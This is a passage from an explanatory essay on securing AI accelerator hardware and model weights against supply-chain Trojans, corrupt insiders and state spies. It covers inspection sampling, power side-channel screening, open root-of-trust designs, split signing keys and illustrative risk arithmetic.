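1 − (1 − *s*)ᵇ

With 3,000 inspections, *s* is 0.03:

| Bad chips among 100,000 | Chance that 3,000 inspections find one | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (1 in 1,000) | About 95% | About 3,000 |
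| 10 | About 26% | About 26,000 |
| 1 | 3% | 95,000 |

If inspectors recognised only half of the bad chips they examined, the 95% would fall to about 78% and the 26% to 14%. Inspection that destroys 3,000 accelerators would also cost over $400 million at $10 million for a rack of 72, although bare chips would cost less.

Sampling works well against careless or greedy suppliers, because they put bad parts into many machines, but poorly against a spy who alters ten chips bound for one customer. A Trojan in the foundry's master patterns would be in every chip, so any sample would contain it, but the inspector would still have to recognise it.

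*Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) proposes a cheaper step between ordinary testing and the laboratory, which is to measure every chip's power use and send only those with unusual readings for close examination. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose this screening flagged 1% of good chips and 80% of altered ones. With ten altered chips among 100,000, the laboratory would receive about 1,000 good chips and eight altered ones, and would almost certainly find at least one of the eight. The method needs a trustworthy chip for comparison, because if every chip had the same Trojan, none would stand out.

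Engineers can also check the design before manufacture. *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* (Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, 2025) reviews the available tools. Tools that analyse a design can find flaws early, but they struggle with large chips and generally can't test for several kinds of attack together. Tests on finished chips run at full speed but show little of what happens inside. The review also found no standard platform for checking the security of AI accelerators, and less research on TPUs than on GPUs.

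### More suppliers and screened staff

Buying from several suppliers sounds like an obvious precaution, and the SL5 draft recommends it where the market allows. Whether it protects secrets depends on how the parts fit together. Suppose each of two makers has a 1% chance of being corrupt, independently. If traffic passes through one maker's encryption device and then the other's, a spy needs both to be corrupt:

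0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

But if a company runs the same model on both makers' accelerators, either one could leak the weights:

1 − 0.99² ≈ 0.02, or 2%

A second kind of accelerator therefore makes theft more likely in this example, but it helps against sabotage because the company can compare results or switch suppliers. The makers may not be independent of each other. Nvidia and AMD design their own accelerators, but both have relied on the Taiwanese foundry TSMC to make them.

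Thiergart and colleagues would screen outside developers as well as staff, and assign them the same sensitivity levels as the AI company's own employees. They also want contractors to pass security requirements on to subcontractors, including suppliers several steps removed. An AI company with a very large order might persuade a chipmaker to accept this, but it would have less influence over a firm that supplies the chipmaker's supplier. The American government's Trusted Foundry programme might help with some components, but private companies can use it only when working under a government contract.

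### Open designs and split signing keys

A buyer could have more confidence in a root of trust whose design anyone can read, because outsiders can look for backdoors in it. OpenTitan, a project that Google launched in 2019 with the non-profit lowRISC and others, publishes a complete design for a root-of-trust chip. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced in 2022, is an open design for a root of trust inside larger data-centre chips. Rival companies that share such a design also each have a reason to check it.

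An open design doesn't prove that the foundry followed it. Somebody has to compare the finished chip with the published files, which is easier for a small root-of-trust chip made with older technology than for a whole accelerator. But if the root of trust is a separate chip, its connection to the accelerator becomes another place to attach an interposer. If it is inside the accelerator, inspectors have to examine a chip that is much harder to check. Either way, the maker keeps the design of the rest of the accelerator, which handles the weights, secret.

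Splitting the firmware-signing key addresses a different danger, the single dishonest signer. With some signature schemes, the holders never have to reassemble the key, so no machine ever contains all of it. In a simplified version of the RSA scheme, the signature on a message *m* is *m*ᵈ, where *d* is the secret key and the arithmetic wraps round at a fixed number. Suppose two holders have random shares with *d* = *d*₁ + *d*₂. Each raises *m* to the power of their own share, and anyone can multiply the results:

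*m*^*d*₁ × *m*^*d*₂ = *m*^(*d*₁ + *d*₂) = *m*ᵈ

The result is an ordinary signature, so existing chips would accept it without any change. Neither holder can sign alone, and a thief has to steal both shares.

Two honest key holders may still sign bad firmware if an engineer has hidden a flaw in it. Comparing separate builds, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend, would expose code added during the build, but only careful review can expose a flaw in the source itself. The key holders should work for different organisations, preferably in different countries, so that no single employer or government can order both to sign. Chipmakers have commercial reasons to resist giving an outsider a key, since the outsider could delay an urgent repair.

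### Less risk, or the same risk in fewer hands

Hardware defences arguably reduce total risk. Customers already have to trust the chipmaker, since a foundry can put a Trojan in an accelerator whether or not the chip has confidential computing. Encryption and attestation mean they no longer have to trust other people, such as administrators, as Nvidia stresses. Far fewer people hold signing keys than work as technicians, so a company or government can watch the key holders more closely.

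One argument against these defences is that they create new secrets worth stealing. A stolen identity key is useless unless attestation is in use, in which case a thief might use the key to obtain a model. A stolen signing key might endanger every customer at once. AI companies can vet their own technicians but usually have to take the chipmaker's word about its staff. The fear that the maker itself may be the spy has a precedent. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold weakened encryption machines to governments around the world.

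Some invented numbers show where the two sides differ. Suppose an industry has 1,000 technicians, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning corrupt in a year, and each corrupt technician exposes one model. Good hardware stops them all but relies on ten key holders, any of whom could expose 50 models:

| Assumption | Expected number of models exposed per year |
|---|---|
| No hardware defence | 1,000 × 0.001 × 1 = 1 |
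| Defence, with key holders as corruptible as technicians | 10 × 0.001 × 50 = 0.5 |
| Defence, with key holders ten times as corruptible | 10 × 0.01 × 50 = 5 |

In the middle row, the average loss is half as large, but it comes as a disaster roughly once a century. The last row may be more realistic against a state, which would try much harder to recruit someone who could give it access to 50 models. If any two of the ten holders had to cooperate, the expected loss in that row would fall from 5 to about 0.2, because there are 45 pairs, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance that both holders are corrupt. That assumes the holders turn corrupt independently, which they wouldn't if one government could coerce them all.

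The hardware defences almost certainly reduce risk for an AI company worried about criminals and its own technicians. Their benefit against a state's highest-priority operation is much less certain unless the makers split their keys and let outsiders check their work. Trust is hardest to establish for chips that restrict what their owners can do, because the dispute over backdoors partly involves customers who mainly suspect the chipmaker's own government.
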